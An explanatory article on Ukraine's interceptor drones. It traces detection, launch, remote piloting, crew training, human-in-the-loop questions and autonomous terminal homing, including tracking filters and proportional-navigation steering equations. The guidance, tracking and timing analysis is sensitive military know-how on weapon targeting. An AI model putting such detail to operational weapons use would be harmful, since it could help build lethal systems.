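# Autonomous Terminal Homing and Remote Piloting in Military Interceptor Drones, and Who Decides to Strike

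## What an interceptor drone is and how an interception proceeds

An interceptor drone is a small uncrewed aircraft that destroys another aircraft, nearly always a drone, by colliding with it or exploding beside it. The type emerged from Ukraine's war with Russia, which is also the source of most public evidence about it. Justin Bronk, who studies air power at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think-tank, calls interceptors "essentially cheap propellor powered missiles" in RUSI's *Four Years On* (2026). This describes their job fairly but leaves out the pilot. In many designs, a person on the ground watches video from the drone's camera and steers it until the hit, which is called remote piloting. In others, onboard software takes over the steering for the last part of the flight, which is called terminal homing.

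Ukrainian crews hunt two main kinds of drone. Reconnaissance drones such as Russia's Orlan-10 watch the front, typically from 2,000 to 5,000 metres up. One-way attack drones fly to a target on the ground and explode. Russia's most common attack drone is the Geran-2, a licensed copy of Iran's Shahed-136, and Ukrainians often call both Shaheds. Cheap decoys called Gerberas fly with the attack drones.

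The two jobs favour different aircraft, as Ukrainska Pravda's *Hunting Shahed and Orlan UAVs* (2026) explains. Against reconnaissance drones, crews use fixed-wing interceptors, small aeroplanes launched from a catapult that can fly for more than an hour and can land and be reused if they find nothing. Against groups of Gerans, crews prefer multicopters, which take off vertically on several rotors and can reach 350 km/h or more but soon drain their batteries. A crew can launch a multicopter within a minute of placing it on the pad. A fixed-wing interceptor takes about 15 minutes to prepare, and the catapult takes about as long to reload, so crews cannot launch them in swarms. The division is not strict, since the head of one manufacturer says in RBC-Ukraine's *Як дрони-перехоплювачі полюють на "Шахеди"*, an August 2026 explainer on interceptor crews, that winged designs are faster than multicopters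 when built for speed.

### Why Ukraine began to build them

Jack Watling, also of RUSI, recounts the early history in RUSI's *Octopus Adds an Additional Layer to Ukraine's Air Defences*. Once Russia had its own Geran production line, Ukraine was using expensive air defence missiles against the drones at a rate it could not sustain, and the number of drones was bound to grow. The drones also flew low, under the radar horizon of most defended sites, so more of them could reach a target at once than the local defences could handle. In Watling's example, 75 Gerans attacked a Patriot, the American long-range missile system, one after another. The defenders shot down 73, but the attack still damaged the Patriot.

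Ukraine first found the drones cheaply and shot them down with guns. It built a dense network of acoustic sensors, which initially used mobile phones, according to RUSI's *A Decade-Long Struggle to Thwart Iran's Drones Carries Warnings for the UK*. Reports from the sensors and mobile spotters went onto a digital map that every air defence unit could see. Teams with heavy machine guns and searchlights then drove to the Gerans' projected path and fired at them as they passed. This worked for a while, but it required some 50,000 personnel. Russia then flew the Gerans as high as 13,000 feet (about 4,000 metres), beyond the guns' range. Intelligence in early 2024 also pointed to a steep rise in Geran numbers the following year.

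That left a target too cheap to spend missiles on and too high for machine guns. First-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot flies through an onboard camera, were the first to fill part of the gap. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine develops AI-powered drones to intercept Shaheds* (2026) dates the first FPV shoot-down of a fixed-wing attack drone to February 2024. Watling dates the real proof of the method to that summer, when FPV pilots began hunting slow reconnaissance drones. Their drones could not climb fast enough to catch Gerans reliably, and purpose-built interceptors followed. One of these, the British-Ukrainian Octopus, was ready for mass production by the start of 2025, but legal and bureaucratic problems over intellectual property within the Ukrainian government delayed it until the autumn.

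By that time other interceptors were already in wide use. Ukraine built about 100,000 of them in 2025, according to official statements cited by RBC-Ukraine, and the law and policy site Just Security reports output of up to 1,000 a day by early 2026. Interceptors are attractive because they can cost far less than the attack drones they target. Ukrainska Pravda puts the price of a typical interceptor at 50,000 to 100,000 hryvnias (roughly $1,140 to $2,275), while Just Security reports that the attack drones cost as much as $50,000 each.

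Interceptors remain one of several layers of air defense. Bronk describes deep belts of mobile teams behind the front and the border, armed with guns and shoulder-fired missiles as well as interceptors. These teams now bring down most of the Gerans and Gerberas that Ukraine shoots down, though Bronk does not say what share interceptors alone destroy. Each team covers only a small area, so the method needs many crews and a lot of territory. Ukraine still needs larger missiles against cruise and ballistic missiles. Russia has adapted by flying Gerans low again and fitting some with jet engines. A manufacturer told Breaking Defense's *How Ukraine tries to intercept Russian drones more effectively — and affordably* (2026) that the jet-powered ones are too fast for existing interceptors.

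### From detection to mid-course guidance

An interception begins with *detection*. The defenders need continual updates on the target's position, height, speed and heading, nearly all of which come from sensors. Ukrainian crews rely mainly on radars that measure height as well as distance and direction, and that can detect a drone tens of kilometres away. Each crew works in a set zone tied to one radar, while situation centres receive data from dozens of radars. Human spotters still matter because radar can miss low-flying drones. A company commander told Ukrainska Pravda that some Gerans had appeared almost directly overhead without ever showing on radar, because trees and terrain had hidden them.

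The next step is the *choice of target*. Whoever chooses has to know that the track is hostile, that an interceptor can reach it in time, and that no other weapon would be more suitable. In the Ukrainian system, people from the various units decide together in the situation centres which air defence assets to use. The crew, already in position with its equipment checked, waits for target data and an order. Software can do some of this sorting. Tech Wars' *Off the Trigger* (2026), a newsletter whose author discloses a tie to one of the suppliers, reports a company's statement that its system can divide a group of incoming targets among several interceptors.

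*Launch* depends on an estimate of where the two aircraft can meet before the interceptor's battery runs out. That depends on closing speed, the rate at which the distance between them shrinks. *The Three Developments Pushing Autonomy in UAVs* (Lange, 2026) gives the example of an interceptor flying at 200 km/h behind a Shahed-136 cruising at 185 km/h. The interceptor gains only 15 km/h, so it would need 20 minutes to close a 5-kilometre gap. Multicopters made by TAF Industries, a large Ukrainian manufacturer, can fly for 15 minutes at most. Crews therefore try to meet the target from the side or head-on, which means launching early and from the right place. A navigator or a computer can work out the meeting point, and a person normally gives the order to launch. SkyFall, another Ukrainian manufacturer, says it is testing interceptors that would take off automatically once radar detects an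 attack (Maria Varenikova, New York Times, June 2026).

*Mid-course guidance* brings the interceptor from the launch pad to the point where its own camera can see the target. It requires the positions of both aircraft, which the radar can track. In a piloted interception, the navigator follows the target's movement and tells the pilot where to fly. Software can do the same work if it receives the radar data directly. UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian AI Interceptors Are Now Downing Russian Shahed Drones Autonomously* describes a system that draws on Ukraine's national radar network in this way.

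### The signals in between

Up to this point the interceptor depends on outside signals. The control link carries the pilot's commands to the drone and the drone's video back to the ground, so a pilot who loses the link loses both. Most links use radio, but some designs use a cable that unspools behind the aircraft. The fixed-wing interceptors that Ukrainska Pravda's reporters saw have a radio link with a range of 35 kilometres.

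Satellite navigation, such as the American GPS, lets the drone calculate its own position from the timing of radio signals sent by several satellites. The target's position has to come from radar or another sensor. Satellite navigation is not always necessary, because a ground radar that tracks the interceptor can show the crew where it is.

Jamming drowns a radio signal in noise. Jamming the control link can break up the video or stop commands from arriving, and jamming satellite navigation can leave the receiver unable to fix its position. Spoofing replaces a real signal with a false one. According to a briefing by ICAO (2026), the United Nations aviation agency, fake GPS signals overpower the real ones and the receiver accepts a false position, time or altitude. For an aircraft on autopilot, this can be worse than losing the signal, because the false position looks valid. EASA (2026),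 the European Union's aviation safety agency, advises airline crews to check their position without relying on satellites, and the same logic applies to a drone.

### The last seconds

*Sighting* is the point at which the target appears in the interceptor's own camera. Either a pilot has to find it on a screen or software has to find it in the image data. The instructors and manufacturers that RBC-Ukraine interviewed for its explainer say that this stage and what follows are the hardest part of the work. A Geran is dark and often flies at night, which is why many interceptors carry thermal cameras. Lange's head-on case pairs a 300 km/h interceptor with the same Shahed, for a closing speed of 485 km/h, or about 135 metres a second. A survey of designs by Butterworth-Hayes lists one interceptor of roughly that speed whose camera can recognise a target at up to 600 metres. At that closing speed,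 recognition at 600 metres leaves the crew about four and a half seconds before impact. Software can give the crew more time by spotting the target sooner. At a SkyFall test that the New York Times attended, it marked a replica Shahed on the pilot's screen long before the pilot could have seen it.

*Lock-on* is when the seeker (the onboard sensor and its software) begins to follow one object. An interceptor that a pilot flies all the way to the target does not need it. With a seeker, a person or the software must pick out the target in the image. TAF Industries describes a system in which the software recognises the Shahed and the operator presses a button to lock on. Lange describes seekers that lock on automatically once the software's confidence is high enough, after which the pilot triggers the homing. If the control link fails, the homing starts without the pilot.

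In the *final approach*, the interceptor has to steer continuously to follow the target's position in the camera image. Some Gerans make this harder with a rear-facing camera that triggers an evasive turn when an interceptor comes close. A remote pilot's corrections arrive with a delay because the video has to reach the ground before the pilot can respond. Homing software uses the camera image directly and needs neither the control link nor satellites.

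*Collision or explosion* requires judging distance and aim. Pilots try to hit the warhead at the front of the Geran, because a drone merely knocked off course can fall and explode on the ground. Some interceptors ram the target, and others carry a charge that the operator sets off beside it. Makers of fixed-wing types often wire the charge to explode only on command, so that the crew can land an unused drone safely. One Ukrainian unit flew the same interceptor 50 times. Butterworth-Hayes also lists rarer methods, including nets and a shotgun that can fire automatically. Someone then has to check whether the strike worked. Euromaidan Press describes an interception in which a pilot in an underground bunker set off the charge beside a reconnaissance drone 5 kilometres up, and the crew waited some minutes for radar to confirm the kill.

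### "In the loop" and "on the loop"

Accounts of these weapons often use two phrases from military policy. A human is "in the loop" if they must approve each attack, and "on the loop" if the weapon can attack without their approval while they watch and can stop it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), which explains United States policy to Congress, adds "out of the loop" for weapons that select and attack targets without further human involvement. It also notes that American policy counts even a "fire and forget" missile as in the loop, because a person chose the target before firing.

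The labels "in the loop" and "on the loop" fit single steps of an interception better than a whole weapon. One example is an interceptor from the start-up MaXon Systems, which Ukraine tried in combat in the Kharkiv region in 2026. According to *Next-generation interceptors*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, an operator watches the tracks, selects a target and gives the command to engage, and the system then guides the drone, identifies the enemy aircraft and attacks it. The operator is in the loop when selecting the target, because no attack starts without the command. After that, Tech Wars reports, the operator can only call the attack off, which means being on the loop. If jamming cut the link during the final approach and the drone carried on, nobody could stop it. The operator also approves only a track on a display, and the software alone later decides whether the object in front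 of the camera is the right one.

Published accounts of this system differ on when the last human decision comes. DroneXL (2026), a trade site, writes that MaXon leaves the operator to select the target and give a final strike order. In the ministry's account, the order to engage comes at the start and the software carries out the rest of the interception. If DroneXL is right, a person is in the loop at the end of the flight as well as at the beginning.

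## How a pilot flies an interceptor onto its target

In the MaXon design, software does all the steering once the operator has chosen a target. That was still unusual in mid-2026. DroneXL reports that SkyFall counted dozens of software-assisted strikes on Shahed-type drones between November and June, compared with thousands of interceptions in all. Usually a person watching a screen flew the interceptor until it hit the target or exploded beside it.

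A piloted interceptor needs a crew of three or four. The pilot steers the drone, following the navigator's directions. A technician or sapper (a soldier trained in explosives) assembles the drone and fits the charge, and larger crews add an engineer for the catapult or the antennas. In LB.ua's training-site report *Drone itself is just ammunition* (2026), an instructor explains that crew members also learn each other's jobs, since the pilot may have to fix a drone when the technician is elsewhere.

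The navigator's job may be harder than the pilot's. In *Interceptor Training and Employment*, Bower and Martire (2026) say the navigator should ideally be the more experienced of the two. Bower and Martire are American soldiers who took a Ukrainian course on the P1-SUN, SkyFall's interceptor.

### Getting to the right piece of sky

Reuters' *Inside Ukraine's drive to defeat the dreaded Shahed drone* (2026) describes four soldiers in a van in the Kharkiv region, watching coloured dots on a screen. Once a Shahed appears on their radar, they have only a few minutes before it flies out of range. How the navigator gets the pilot close enough in that time depends on the equipment. If the radar tracks both aircraft, the navigator can direct the pilot until the two tracks meet. The bunker crew in Euromaidan Press' *Russian spy drones owned the sky*, who hunted reconnaissance drones in 2025, navigated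 by landmarks. The navigator had three screens showing a live map of everything in the air, a radar feed and a satellite image of the ground. The pilot flew low with the camera pointing down, and the navigator matched the landscape in the video to the satellite image. The navigator also radioed compass bearings to the sapper outside, who turned a directional antenna to keep its narrow beam on the drone and had to aim more exactly as the drone flew farther away.

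Tracking data can leave the interceptor far from its target. Luka, a soldier training at the site that LB.ua visited, says programs that plot a target's path can be off by a kilometre. He says the best data comes straight from a well-calibrated radar with a good operator. On his crew's previous interceptor, the pilot could start looking for the target on screen only from about 200 metres away. A circle with a one-kilometre radius covers 25 times the area of one with a 200-metre radius, which helps explain why Luka calls a shoot-down a stroke of luck.

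### Finding a speck on a screen

At first the target is a few dark or bright pixels, and how easily the pilot can find it depends heavily on the background. From below, the pilot looks for it against the sky, which is fairly plain unless there is cloud, while from above it has fields, trees and roads behind it. Pilots of Signum, a Ukrainian drone battalion, fly above the Shahed with the camera pointing down, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Downing Shaheds as a hobby* (2025). One of them, call sign Turyst, describes losing Shaheds against the terrain.

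The bunker crew found targets nearly impossible to spot after dark. Thermal cameras help because they make their picture from heat instead of light. The LITAVR's pilot can switch between a day camera and a thermal one in flight, according to *Intercepting targets at 350 km/h* from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. Jet-powered drones should be easier to spot with a thermal camera because the heat of their engines makes them stand out, a veteran drone operator argues in The New Voice of Ukraine's *Massive thermal footprint leaves Russian turbojet drones exposed to IR interceptors* (2026).

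Cloud and fog are harder to overcome. Borys, who commands the crew Reuters visited, recalls a night when they launched ten times and did not find a single Shahed. On the night of the visit, fog forced them to give up. A front-line commander, call sign Ramzes, says in Defence Blog's *Ukraine’s drone hunters can’t keep up with Russia’s fastest drones* that his crews bring down almost every wave in clear weather, but nearly all the Shaheds can get through when they fly inside cloud. He adds that guidance software does not guarantee finding them either.

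The head of the training project told LB.ua that no camera had yet coped with bad weather, but the instructor Denys objected that he had flown interceptions in hail, heavy snow and fog, all by hand. He may well have, but Borys's ten empty launches suggest that a skilled pilot cannot count on intercepting a target in such weather. According to Ukrainska Pravda, cloud sometimes helps crews by forcing reconnaissance drones down to 1,000 to 1,500 metres, where they can be easier to attack.

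### Lining up and closing in

Once pilots can see the target, they fly by eye and rely less on the navigator's directions. They have to get onto the target's path at a useful angle and at a speed that leaves time to correct. Too much speed is as bad as too little. Turyst's crew failed for about a month before its first success in July 2025. Turyst would approach at 300 km/h behind a Shahed flying at about 170 km/h, overshoot it and drain the battery trying again. Marauder, the pilot in the Euromaidan Press bunker, says success comes from making small adjustments, slowing down and getting the angle right.

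In many videos, the pilot brings the interceptor alongside the Shahed or slightly ahead of it, close to the warhead, before setting off the charge. Sometimes the charge fails, and the pilot rams the target instead. Pavlo Litovkin, a drone instructor interviewed in *Does the U.S. Have a Drone Defense Problem?* (Lapatina, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026), had heard of three cases in which trainees brought Shaheds down by ramming the engine with unarmed interceptors.

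Some reconnaissance drones and some Gerans turn away from an approaching interceptor. A fixed-wing interceptor that turns too sharply while chasing them can stall, meaning its wings stop producing enough lift.

### What speed and delay do to steering

The direction of approach changes the pilot's task more than anything else. In Lange's head-on example, a 300 km/h interceptor and a 185 km/h Shahed close at about 135 metres a second. If the same interceptor comes from behind, it closes at only 115 km/h, or about 32 metres a second.

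Video lag, the pilot's reaction time and the time a command takes to reach the interceptor all delay a remote pilot's corrections. If the total delay is 0.2 seconds, the distance to the target shrinks by 27 metres in a head-on approach before a correction begins to act, but by only 6 metres in an approach from behind.

The assumed total delay of 0.2 seconds is probably too short. Pfeiffer and Scaramuzza (2021), in *Human-Piloted Drone Racing*, tracked the eyes of 21 experienced racing-drone pilots in a simulator and found an average of 0.22 seconds between an eye movement and the matching stick command. That alone exceeds the assumed total, and it doesn't include video delay or the time a pilot needs to notice something new.

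Video delay varies widely with the equipment. *Embodied Flight with a Drone* (2017) reports 48 milliseconds for an FPV camera with goggles. *UAV Control with Vision-based Hand Gesture Recognition over Edge-Computing* (2025) gives 80 to 120 milliseconds for drone video over Wi-Fi. *AirSwarm* (2025) measured a video delay of about 175 milliseconds on a small hovering drone, mostly because of compression and the limits of the Wi-Fi link. Commands took another 26 milliseconds. These are all research set-ups, not military interceptors, so the figures show only a plausible range.

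Adding the pilots' 220 milliseconds gives a total delay of about 0.27 seconds with the FPV figure and about 0.42 seconds with the *AirSwarm* figures. The table applies these delays to three approaches, including a 250 km/h interceptor meeting a jet-powered Geran-4 flying at 400 km/h. The last column shows how long the pilot has if the target first becomes visible at 200 metres, the distance Luka mentioned.

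| Approach | Closing speed | Gap closed in 0.2 s (assumed) | In 0.27 s | In 0.42 s | Time from 200 m to impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 km/h interceptor, 185 km/h Shahed, from behind | 32 m/s | 6 m | 9 m | 13 m | 6.3 s |
| Same aircraft, head-on | 135 m/s | 27 m | 36 m | 57 m | 1.5 s |
| 250 km/h interceptor, 400 km/h Geran-4, head-on | 181 m/s | 36 m | 49 m | 76 m | 1.1 s |

When a Shahed flies straight, a good pilot steers for where it will be, so the interceptor does not miss by these distances. They matter when the aim is off or the target turns, because the pilot then needs time to move the interceptor sideways. If the interceptor can accelerate sideways at 10 metres per second squared (an assumed value, roughly the pull of gravity), a pilot who spots the target head-on at 200 metres can shift the interceptor's path by about 8 metres before impact, after a 0.2-second delay.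 From behind, the same pilot can shift it by well over 100 metres.

The racing pilots looked at each gate about 1.5 seconds before reaching it, which is as long as the head-on interception lasts from first sight to impact. But they were flying towards stationary gates and covered only 16 metres in that time.

A chase from behind is much easier to fly, provided the interceptor is fast enough. According to Defence Blog, crews work on the basis that it should be at least 25 percent faster than its target. Russia has repeatedly reduced that margin. A specialist at the Ukrainian charity Come Back Alive told Reuters that one early interceptor became useless after four months, when the Russians raised the Shahed's speed from 170 to more than 200 km/h.

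If the 250 km/h interceptor in the table chased a Geran-4 flying at 400 km/h, it would fall about 42 metres further behind every second, so its pilot would have to meet the target from the front or side. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian intelligence* reports that the Geran-4 can manoeuvre at 300 to 400 km/h and reach 500. According to Ukrainska Pravda's *The jet threat* (2026), human reactions may no longer be fast enough at such speeds, which is one reason Ukrainian developers want more automation.

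But the jets burn so much fuel at full speed that on long routes they slow to the pace of ordinary Shaheds, and they also lose speed when they turn. Pilots have learned to catch them at those moments. Interceptors have also become faster. *1020th Regiment Interceptor Drone Destroyed Geran-5 at a Speed of 425 km/h* (Safronov, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a crew in the Chernihiv region destroyed a Geran-5, a larger jet model, flying at 425 km/h.

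### Training, skill and strain

Pilots must be able to fly an ordinary FPV drone well before learning to fly an interceptor. The course that Bower and Martire took began by giving students two attempts at an obstacle course, with no warm-up. Nearly half failed, although most of the class had just finished three weeks of FPV training.

Those who passed spent three hours on theory and then flew for four days, twice a day as pilot and twice a day as navigator. Each flight was a loop of about 10 kilometres, flown at 100 to 800 metres, and lasted 10 to 15 minutes. Students had to change the camera position, the flight mode and the direction of the stick controls in the right order without losing control of the aircraft. On the fourth day the navigator also operated the antenna. Students then took a written exam and a test flight, and some failed one or the other. The test flight ended with a safe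 landing or a simulated explosion over a landmark, which is much easier to find than a Shahed at night.

Members of the same unit disagree about how hard it is to become a good interceptor pilot. Turyst told Ukrainska Pravda that anyone who already flies FPV drones can master an interceptor, and that a young civilian could do the job after 50 hours of training. Soloma, a Signum engineer, says that pilots who can handle these drones well are very hard to find, and he wants guidance software because so much manual work leaves room for error. Turyst's own month of failures somewhat supports Soloma's view. Turyst says his crew made fewer mistakes after its first successes because they were less anxious.

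Fast reflexes seem to matter less than tactics. In Kyiv Post's *World's Best Combat Drone Pilots*, top Ukrainian pilots who attack ground targets say the best of them owe their results to tactics and to knowledge of electronics, radio and Russian countermeasures. Interceptor pilots may differ, since they have less time at the end, but by the arithmetic above, a slow approach from behind gives them several extra seconds, far more than fast reflexes could save.

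Crews wait for hours and then have to fly well at once. In ArmyInform's *10 minutes to intercept* (2026), one pilot describes a shift that lasted from eleven at night until five the next day, in temperatures as low as minus 11 degrees. In Litnarovych's *Ukrainian Interceptor Drones Tear Through Russian Shahed Swarms With 95% Kill Rate*, a pilot with the call sign Hulk says his crew once destroyed 17 Shaheds in an hour and a half. The record for a single crew's shift is 47 targets with 54 drones. Many volunteers do this after a day at a civilian job, and Signum's crew hunted Shaheds on days off from the front. Tiredness probably makes crews miss some targets, but these accounts do not measure how accuracy changes over a night.

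Pilots are also a bottleneck. Lithuania's defence minister, Robertas Kaunas, estimates that stopping 100 attack drones takes at least 100 trained pilots, UNITED24 Media reports. Hulk's 17 kills show that this ratio is too strict when drones arrive one after another, but it makes more sense when they arrive together, because a pilot can fly only one interceptor at a time. Radio space is also limited. Bower and Martire found that only about six to eight of these aircraft could operate in one area before their signals became seriously congested.

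One response is to let the best pilots work from anywhere. A ground crew sets up the drone and antennas, and the pilot flies it remotely over the internet, switching between regions as needed. Hulk has shot down two Shaheds from about 500 kilometres away, and the manufacturer Wild Hornets has shown its Sting interceptor flying 2,000 kilometres from its operator, according to the Kyiv Independent. Flying this way probably adds delay. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) measured an average of 202 milliseconds between camera and screen for a remotely driven car. At 30 km/h, the car covered less than two metres in that time, while an interceptor closing head-on at 485 km/h would cover 27 metres.

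### What steering gives the pilot as a means of control

A pilot who flies an interceptor to impact can keep watching the target and can still turn away, unlike someone who only picks a target on a map. Pilots use both abilities. Crews bring their drones back when they find nothing or when a neighbouring crew gets there first. A LITAVR pilot who finds no target can make the charge safe and fly the drone home. Hulk's crew tries to wait until a Shahed has passed populated areas before attacking, because a damaged one could fall on a house.

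By day, from behind and at close range, the camera view can help the pilot a lot in identifying the target. A Shahed is a large triangular wing, and a pilot with several seconds to look can tell it from a light aircraft. At night the pilot may see only a warm smudge. For most of the flight, then, the pilot relies on the radar track and the command post to judge that the target is hostile, just as an operator who works from a map does. A poor image does little to help crews identify friendly forces, which Bower and Martire call a difficult challenge, especially where the areas of several crews overlap.

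A pilot can turn the interceptor away only if there is enough time. Correcting a course is a trained reflex, but noticing that something is wrong and deciding to abort takes longer. This example assumes one second for that, plus 0.2 seconds for video and commands, which is about what *AirSwarm* measured. A pilot who first sees the target at 200 metres and approaches from behind still has about 160 metres, or five seconds, left when the abort command takes effect. Head-on, less than 40 metres remain, and the interceptor covers them in under 0.3 seconds. Against the Geran-4 in the table, the collision happens before the command takes effect. Seeing the target earlier would help in every case, but only if the image is clear enough to judge.

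What happens if the pilot does nothing also matters. If the charge explodes only on command, a pilot in doubt can leave the switch alone. The interceptor may still hit the target, but the charge won't explode if it only passes close by. An interceptor that is built to ram or to explode on contact, and is already on a collision course, will strike the target if the pilot hesitates.

The pilot therefore mostly decides before the last second whether to close in, from which side, and over what ground. Hulk's crew can wait for a Shahed to fly past a village because their interceptor is fast enough to keep up with it. A pilot who can only meet a jet head-on gets one pass and has to choose where to intercept before the target is in view.

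## How an interceptor homes on its target by itself

Homing software avoids the delays of the radio link and the pilot, but the interceptor's computer still needs time to process each picture. *Planar-Sector LOS Guidance for Interception of Agile Targets with Lifting-Wing Quadcopters* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a processing time of 0.13 to 0.16 seconds on a small research interceptor. At a head-on closing speed of 135 metres a second, the distance to the target shrinks by 18 to 22 metres in that time, compared with 36 to 57 metres during a remote pilot's delay.

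An interceptor homes on its target by repeating a loop. The camera takes a picture, a detector draws a box around the target, a filter estimates how the target is moving, and a steering rule turns that estimate into commands for the motors or control surfaces. The aircraft moves, and the loop starts again with a new picture. Recent research aircraft update their steering about 50 times a second.

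The interceptor can start from a poor position because it keeps correcting its course. A ground radar typically leaves an error of a few hundred metres, according to van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko (2026) in *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning*, while the final approach must be accurate to within metres. The target also grows larger and clearer in the picture as the distance shrinks. Palumbo (2010), in *Guest Editor's Introduction* to a journal issue on homing missiles, writes that this steadily improving information makes homing the most accurate kind of missile guidance.

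*Basic Principles of Homing Guidance* (Palumbo, Blauwkamp and Lloyd, 2010) divides the starting error into an error along the line of sight, the straight line from interceptor to target, and an error across it. Only the error across the line of sight can cause a miss, so the interceptor must turn in time to correct it. If the target is in the right direction but farther away than expected, the interceptor still hits it, but later.

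### Finding the target in the picture

The detector is an image-recognition program trained on labelled pictures. In each frame, it draws a box around anything it classes as a drone and gives a confidence score. The box's position gives the direction to the target. Its width gives a rough distance if the software assumes a wingspan, since an aircraft looks half as wide from twice as far away.

That distance estimate is unreliable. On the camera that van Hamersveld and colleagues used, an aircraft with a 1.7-metre wingspan is about 19 pixels wide at 100 metres and 9 pixels wide at 200. A box that is one pixel too narrow makes the estimate about 6 metres too long at 100 metres and 24 metres too long at 200. The estimate is also wrong if the object is not the assumed size. A bird with an 85-centimetre wingspan at 100 metres looks as wide as the 1.7-metre aircraft at 200 metres.

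Birds are a common cause of false detections, which can send an interceptor after the wrong object. *UAV-DETR* (2026) reports that its new drone detector still sometimes mistook a bird for a drone when the bird had a similar shape and flew close to a real one. The detector also missed small drones that blended into the buildings behind them. *AI-driven Intrusion Detection for UAV in Smart Urban Ecosystems* (2026), a survey, notes that airborne debris can also be mistaken for drones, and that night, haze and glare make ordinary colour cameras less reliable.

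Detecting a drone is harder from an interceptor than from the ground, where the drone usually appears against the sky, because the background changes between sky, fields, trees and buildings as both aircraft move. Liang, Wan and colleagues (2026) argue in *A2A-UAV* that detectors trained on footage from the ground therefore do not transfer directly to an airborne camera. They used a flying drone to record 105,294 samples of other drones by day and night. All the targets were small models made by DJI, so a detector trained only on this collection would have no examples of a Shahed's triangular wing.

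An interceptor can steer most easily when it approaches from behind, but the target can be hardest to see from there because a fixed-wing aircraft looks very thin from that angle. In flight, the detector that van Hamersveld and colleagues used performed worst on this view when the background was cluttered.

### Following it through gaps

The detector works on one frame at a time and often misses the target. For their simulations, van Hamersveld and colleagues assumed it would find the target in about 73 percent of frames at 50 metres and 40 percent at 150 metres. Misses also tend to come in runs, which are harder to bridge than single misses.

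The usual tool for joining the boxes into a track is a Kalman filter, a method from 1960. The filter predicts where the target should be now from its last estimated position, speed and acceleration. If the detector supplies a new box, the filter shifts its estimate towards it, moving further the more reliable the box is compared with the prediction. If there is no box, the filter does what engineers call coasting, keeping the prediction and widening the margin of error.

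A filter can also make up for slow image processing. Liu and colleagues calculate that a target flying at 8 metres a second moves about 1.2 metres while the computer processes the picture. Their filter corrects its estimate for the moment the camera took the picture, then uses stored readings from the interceptor's motion sensors to bring that estimate up to the present. Because those readings cover only the interceptor's own movement, the estimate will still be wrong if the target turned in the meantime.

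Coasting is useful only if the tracked object is real. To reduce false tracks, a tracker can wait for several detections in a row before it accepts a new object. *Edge-Aware Thermal Infrared UAV Swarm Tracking* (2026) added this step for thermal video, in which background heat often causes detections that last a single frame. The overall tracking score rose only slightly, from 0.8236 to 0.8254. Waiting for three frames of ordinary video at 30 frames per second takes 0.1 seconds, during which a head-on interceptor closes more than 13 metres. A bird that stays in view will also pass the test.

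Tracking fails when the target leaves the picture, passes behind something, blurs or comes close to a similar object. In *How Far are Modern Trackers from UAV-Anti-UAV?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 1,810 videos of one drone filming another, about 1.05 million frames, and ran 50 tracking programs on them. They found that the programs fell far short of what a real pursuit would require. Similar objects nearby and changes in light caused particular trouble.

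Even this may overstate how well the programs perform. Tracking tests usually assume that the target is present in the first frame, as *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Anti-UAV Detection via Evidential Fusion and Conflict-Discounted Belief Aggregation* (2026) points out, whereas a working system also has to find it. These tests resemble an interception in which an operator has already locked on to the target. They provide little evidence of how well a seeker that loses its target can pick it out again from the other objects in view.

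### Two steering rules

The simplest way to steer is *pure pursuit*, in which the interceptor always points at the target. Unless the target is flying directly towards or away from the interceptor, the direction to it keeps changing, so the interceptor keeps turning and usually ends up chasing it from behind, which takes longer.

*Proportional navigation* steers towards a meeting point instead. It rests on a rule that sailors use to avoid collisions: if another ship gets closer while its bearing stays the same, the two are going to collide. An interceptor tries to bring that situation about. It turns in proportion to how fast the line of sight is rotating, and flies straight once the rotation stops. Many guided missiles have used some version of this rule for decades. In its basic form, it is

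a = N·Vc·λ̇

Here *a* is the acceleration the interceptor needs at right angles to the line of sight, in metres per second squared. *Vc* is the closing speed in metres per second. *λ̇* ("lambda dot") is the rate at which the line of sight rotates, in radians per second (one radian is about 57 degrees). *N*, the navigation constant, is a number without units that sets how strongly the interceptor responds.

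Palumbo and colleagues show why *N* has to be greater than 2. If *R* is the distance to the target, *λ̈* the rate at which the rotation itself is changing, and *aT* the target's own acceleration across the line of sight, the geometry gives

R·λ̈ − 2·Vc·λ̇ = aT − a

Putting the steering rule in place of *a* turns this into

R·λ̈ = aT − (N − 2)·Vc·λ̇

If the target flies straight, so that *aT* is zero, and the closing speed is constant, the rotation dies away when *N* is above 2, stays the same when *N* is 2, and grows when *N* is lower. With *N* = 3, the rotation shrinks in proportion to the time left, so the interceptor turns hardest at the start and is flying almost straight when it hits.

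The faster an interceptor closes on its target, the harder it must turn for the same rotation of the line of sight. Suppose *N* = 3 and the line of sight rotates at 0.05 radians (just under 3 degrees) a second. In Lange's example of a chase behind a Shahed, the closing speed is 32 metres a second, so the interceptor needs an acceleration of 3 × 32 × 0.05 = 4.8 metres per second squared, about half that of gravity. Head-on, at 135 metres a second, it needs about 20 metres per second squared, or twice that of gravity. An interceptor limited to 10 metres per second squared could follow the rule in the chase but not head-on.

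The head-on interceptor has to turn harder, even though it is correcting a smaller error, because it has less time. If the target is 200 metres away and neither aircraft turns, this rate of rotation leads to a miss of about 63 metres in the chase and 15 metres head-on. The chasing interceptor has 6.3 seconds to correct its course, while the head-on one has 1.5 seconds.

The formula uses the closing speed, which is hard to measure with one small camera. A radar seeker can measure it from the change in frequency of the echo, but Palumbo and colleagues note that this is difficult with an infrared seeker. A camera has to infer it from how quickly the box around the target grows. When van Hamersveld and colleagues tried this, the result was too noisy, so they used the interceptor's own speed instead. In a chase, that speed is higher than the closing speed, so the interceptor turns harder than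 the formula requires. In a head-on approach it is lower, so the interceptor turns less than the formula requires.

The camera also has to keep the target in view. Many missile seekers sit on a pivoting mount that can keep pointing at the target while the missile turns, but the cameras on these research interceptors are fixed to the body, so every turn swings the picture. A multicopter also has to tilt to accelerate, which can push the target towards the edge of the frame. Hong, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *ISB-NMPC* that an interceptor flying at the target as fast as possible can lose sight of it, while keeping the target in the centre slows the approach. Pure pursuit helps because it holds the target near the middle of the picture, whereas proportional navigation points the aircraft ahead of the target and so may lose it.

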